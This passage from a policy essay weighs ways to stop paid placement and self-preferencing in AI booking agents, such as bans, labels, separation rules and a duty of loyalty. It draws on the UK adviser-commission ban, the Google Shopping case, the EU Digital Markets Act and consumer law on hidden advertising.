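A full ban would prohibit sellers from paying to be shown, ranked higher or selected. Breaches would be relatively easy to find, because an auditor can trace payments through contracts and accounts without understanding the model. But companies could disguise the payments. A hotel chain might overpay for the controller's cloud services, or contribute to a joint marketing fund, as Google did with Motorola. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat ordinary commissions. An agent that takes 3% of every booking earns $8.40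 on a $280 room and $6.30 on a $210 room, which creates a mild incentive to favour expensive rooms even if no hotel has paid for a better position. A fixed fee per booking would remove that incentive.

The main cost of a ban is the lost commission income. In the example, the controller earns $40 a year in commissions per user, and each user loses $24 a year by getting worse hotels. If the controller replaced all the commission with a $40 annual fee, users would be $16 a year worse off than before. But hotels would save the $40, and competition might force them to pass much of it on through lower prices, including to guests who never use an agent.

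Labelling is the simplest rule, and it still allows the payments. A regulator can check it by comparing what the company labelled with what advertisers paid for. This works well for a box under an answer, but less well for a sentence in the answer that praises a sponsor. The book-shopping experiment gives little reason to expect much from labels alone, since most people who saw them along with a warning still chose a sponsored book. An approval prompt could do better if it also had to name the best option that hadn't paid for placement, so that users could see what they would give up by choosing the sponsored one. The prompt wouldn't help users who let the agent book without asking.

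A separation rule lets a company sell ads but forbids it from letting payments influence what the agent recommends or does. OpenAI already promises this for ChatGPT's answers. An outsider can't easily verify the promise, but an auditor with access to the system could run the same requests through two copies, one with payment data and one without. If the payment data raised a hotel's share of recommendations from 20% to 22%, about 6,600 requests to each copy would be enough to detect the difference reliably, and software could send them all in a day.

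That test would miss a bias that entered earlier. Suppose a developer tries two versions of its model on real users and keeps the one that brings in more revenue. That version may favour hotels that pay, although it was never given commission rates. A separation rule would therefore also have to keep revenue data out of training and the choice between versions, and auditors would have to read the records of those decisions. This costs more than labelling, but the company keeps its advertising income.

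A duty of loyalty would require the controller to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as the law requires of some financial advisers. It is the only one of the four rules that would cover every point at which an agent can steer the user, including when it asks leading questions, chooses which booking sites to try first or favours the controller's own services. It is also the hardest to enforce. To judge one booking, a court would need to know which hotels the agent had found, what information it had about the user and why it chose as it did. Companies would have to store those records, which would reveal a great deal about the user, and fear of lawsuits might lead companies to make their agents ask for approval of everything.

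The duty of loyalty can also be weaker than it sounds. US investment advisers owe their clients loyalty, but they may keep a conflict of interest if they disclose it fully and the client gives informed consent. An agent's controller could try to obtain that consent in its terms of service, which few people read, and the duty would then protect users little better than a disclosure label.

### What the UK's ban on advisers' commissions did

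Companies that sold pensions and investment funds in the UK used to pay commission to the financial advisers who recommended their products. The advice looked free, and advisers earned more from some products than from others. On 31 December 2012, under the Retail Distribution Review, the regulator banned these commissions on new investment advice to ordinary savers. Advisers had to agree a fee with each client instead.

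Advisers' recommendations changed as the regulator wanted. Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the reform for the Financial Conduct Authority in 2014, found that advisers sold fewer of the products that used to pay high commissions and more of those that had paid little or nothing, such as funds that track a share index. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions.

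But some people lost access to advice. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 in 2011 to about 31,000 at the start of 2013. A government review in 2016 found that the share of firms that wanted clients with more than £100,000 to invest rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. About two-thirds of investment products were sold without advice in 2014–15, up from about 40% three years earlier. The ban can't explain all of this, since the same reform required advisers to hold higher qualifications and several banks were leaving the business anyway. In 2026 the UK introduced a simpler service, "targeted support", partly to help people who can't afford full advice.

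The loss of access would probably be smaller with agents than with human advisers. A human adviser needs hours with each client, so someone with £10,000 to invest is unprofitable without commission. An agent can serve one more user for far less. People who can't afford a subscription could still lose access or get a weaker agent.

The British experience also points to two ways around a ban. Companies sold more products without advice, where the new rules on adviser charging didn't apply. An agent company could likewise call its product a search tool instead of an adviser, so a ban should depend on what the software does. Some large advice firms also recommended funds from their own group. A ban on commissions stops payments between companies but leaves the profit a company makes on its own products, so self-preferencing becomes relatively more profitable. If sellers could no longer pay for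 placement, Google would still earn money when its agent chose Google's own hotel service. A ban on paid placement would work better alongside a rule against self-preferencing.

### Google Shopping and the ban on self-preferencing

The leading European case on self-preferencing concerned Google's shopping comparison service. The European Commission found that Google displayed its own service in a prominent box at the top of search results and used algorithms that pushed rivals down, so that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024, almost 14 years after the Commission opened its investigation.

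To establish the breach, the Commission examined about 1.7 billion search queries and the effect of Google's changes on traffic to rivals. These records existed because many people see much the same page for the same search. An agent gives each user a different answer, so an authority would have to rely on the developer's logs or on test accounts.

The Commission required Google to treat rival comparison services in the same way as its own, without telling it how to rank them. Google responded by running its shopping service as a separate unit that bids against rivals for places in the box, so the rule against self-preferencing in effect produced paid placement. Rivals complained that they had to pay Google most of their profit to appear there, while Google's bids were payments from one part of the company to another.

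The Digital Markets Act makes the principle a fixed duty. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others, and requires ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Act's definition of ranking includes results from virtual assistants and applies even if the user gets only one result. The definition was evidently written with spoken answers in mind, and it also fits an agent that returns a single hotel.

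Even so, Article 6(5) would not stop most paid placement. OpenAI doesn't own a hotel site, so it would not be favouring its own service if ChatGPT put Booking.com first in return for a commission. The fair-conditions requirement might limit such a deal, especially if OpenAI refused Expedia the same terms, but an auction open to everyone could probably satisfy it. The ban on self-preferencing matters more for Google and Amazon, which own services that their agents could favour. It is unclear whether the order in which an agent tries different booking tools counts as ranking.

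### Consumer law on hidden advertising

The EU's rules on hidden advertising apply to companies of any size. Since 2022, EU law has treated it as unfair in all circumstances for a company to show a consumer search results that include ads or paid rankings without clearly disclosing the payment. The payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission in return for a better position. An ordinary commission or listing fee doesn't count unless it is meant to improve the ranking. If an agent's controller charged every hotel a 15% commission and gave none of them a higher position in return, this rule would not require a label.

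It is unclear whether a single recommendation from an agent counts as "search results". If a court decided that it didn't, the general EU ban on hiding the commercial purpose of a practice would still apply. These rules are now relevant to ChatGPT, which began showing ads in 31 European countries in August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Since 2002, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has told search engines that they should distinguish paid results from the rest. In 2020 the comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC accused it of selling positions in rankings of financial products that it had presented as objective. If payments influenced ChatGPT's answers despite OpenAI's promise, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its users, even if no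 rule required it to keep ads and answers separate. That argument would be harder to make against a company that had promised nothing, although hidden advertising can be deceptive by itself.

In 2019 Expedia, Booking.com and four other booking sites agreed with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to tell users when the commission a hotel paid had affected its ranking. The CMA also considers businesses responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, as they are for their staff. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies without going to court first, by up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, for breaking consumer law. For a personal agent, the developer would have those duties as well as the hotel.

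Regulators can therefore act against hidden payments now, without first deciding whether an assistant is a gatekeeper. The French Autorité de la concurrence recommends applying existing law fully before writing new rules, and adopting any new rules at EU level. It also asks competition authorities to pay particular attention to what influences how agents select, rank or recommend services. The law is weaker where the payment is visible but the user never looks, and where a company steers people towards its own services without any payment.

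### Does the Digital Markets Act cover AI assistants?

If a gatekeeper builds AI into a service that the Commission has already designated under the Act, the duties for that service cover the AI too. The Commission is checking whether AI Overviews in Google Search comply with Article 6(5), according to *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). A stand-alone assistant is covered only if it fits one of the Act's listed categories and the Commission designates it. So if Google favoured its own hotel service in AI Mode, it might break the law, while the same answer in the separate Gemini app might not.

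Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that in June 2026 large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants, which could lead to designations. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is very large and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025. The three-year condition could delay a presumption, but the Commission can also designate a company that it expects to become entrenched soon.

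It is harder to decide which of the Act's categories covers AI agents. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to spoken or written requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. An agent that books a hotel through Booking.com fits that definition, but a chatbot that only explains the history of Chicago fits it badly. ICLE reports that legal scholars disagree about whether the existing wording is enough or the Commission should open an investigation into adding a new category.

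*New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers* (2026), a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, argues for intervention. Colville, who presents the report's argument, fears that a dominant agent company could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour partners and advertisers, and use what it knows about each person to charge them the most they would pay. He also sees a political danger in the same few companies influencing which news people read. He accepts that these risks are lower when users can easily change agents, so his case depends on a forecast that the market will concentrate and people will become locked in.

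ICLE, which also published the scholars' brief supporting Google in the search appeal, doubts that forecast. It argues that lawmakers wrote the Act for large companies that run a platform and compete on it, while OpenAI and Anthropic grew without owning one. It also argues that the users of an AI model gain little from other people's use of it, so one company is less likely to dominate the market. It warns that duties written now could stop developers from experimenting before anyone knows what the market will look like. But ICLE concedes that the Act's logic supports extending it to AI companies, since its purpose is to intervene before companies' market positions become entrenched. The Commission considers the Act adequate without amendment.

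ICLE argues persuasively that new companies can enter the market easily, and the growth of ChatGPT supports this. But competition can't restrain hidden steering if users don't notice it. Company size makes little difference to that problem, so rules on disclosure and separation should cover small agents too. Size matters more for self-preferencing and the commissions merchants have to pay, because a hotel can stop working with a small agent that treats it badly.

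Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, proposes a lighter American version called assistant neutrality, based on consumer protection. Users could easily change which assistant a button or spoken phrase opens, assistants would disclose their sources, and rivals could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms. Companies would also publish figures such as the share of answers that name their sources. She avoids telling companies how to rank results, partly because the FTC closed an investigation into Google's search ranking in 2013 without finding a violation. Her plan would help publishers and rival assistants but do little about paid placement, since an agent could list its sources accurately and still choose the hotel that paid. To address that, the plan would also need a duty to disclose payments.

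### Free access, new sellers and neutral rankings

Companies defend advertising mainly by arguing that it pays for free access, though so far it covers little of the cost. ChatGPT's advertising income, at an annual rate of $1 billion, is less than $1 for each weekly user and about a fourteenth of the loss that OpenAI had projected. But that rate grew tenfold between late March and late August, and agents cost more to run than chatbots. A ban would therefore remove little funding today but perhaps a great deal in a few years. The free-access argument is weaker against a rule requiring separation, because companies could still show ads next to an honest recommendation.

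Another defence is that paid placement helps new sellers. Language models tend to recommend famous brands, so an independent hotel with no reputation might never appear unless it could pay. Sahni and Zhang's *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* offers some support from search. In an experiment with 3.3 million US search engine users, people who saw more prominent ads used the engine more than those who saw fewer, and the ads sent more traffic to newer websites. These ads appeared on an ordinary results page, where people could easily skip them.

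The figures from ChatGPT are less convincing. In *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), one measurement company reports that 93% of the visitors ChatGPT ads sent to the leather goods brand Portland Leather were new. Another reports that 67% of the additional purchases that ads produced for the wellness brand Dose came from new customers. Both companies work with OpenAI's advertisers, and their figures count people who were new to the brand, whom well-known companies can also attract. The initial $200,000 minimum excluded almost every small business. OpenAI has since let small businesses buy ads directly, and it says they now account for a material share of the business.

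Auctions can also work against newcomers. Suppose an independent hotel makes $20 on a booking and a chain makes $40, and one click in 20 leads to a booking at either. The independent hotel can pay at most $1 a click and the chain $2. If the auction ranks ads by bid multiplied by the chance of a click, and both bid their maximum, the independent hotel would win only if people were more than twice as likely to click on its ad. An agent could help newcomers more directly by reserving one of its five suggestions for a randomly chosen hotel that meets the user's requirements and has few reviews. The user would lose little, the newcomer would pay nothing, and the agent would learn whether the hotel was any good.

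Defenders of paid placement also argue that nobody can define a neutral ranking, and they are right that any order reflects a judgement. Ranking by price favours basic hotels, ranking by reviews favours established ones, and ranking by past bookings favours whichever hotel the agent recommended before. A rule that required a neutral ranking would leave a regulator arguing over how much factors such as breakfast and distance from the centre should count. Separation avoids this problem because the regulator only has to compare the same agent with and without the payment. The developer can still prefer cheap or quiet hotels, provided that payment doesn't change the preference. Self-preferencing is harder to test because the agent may have better information about its owner's hotel service than about any other, which would be a legitimate reason to choose it.
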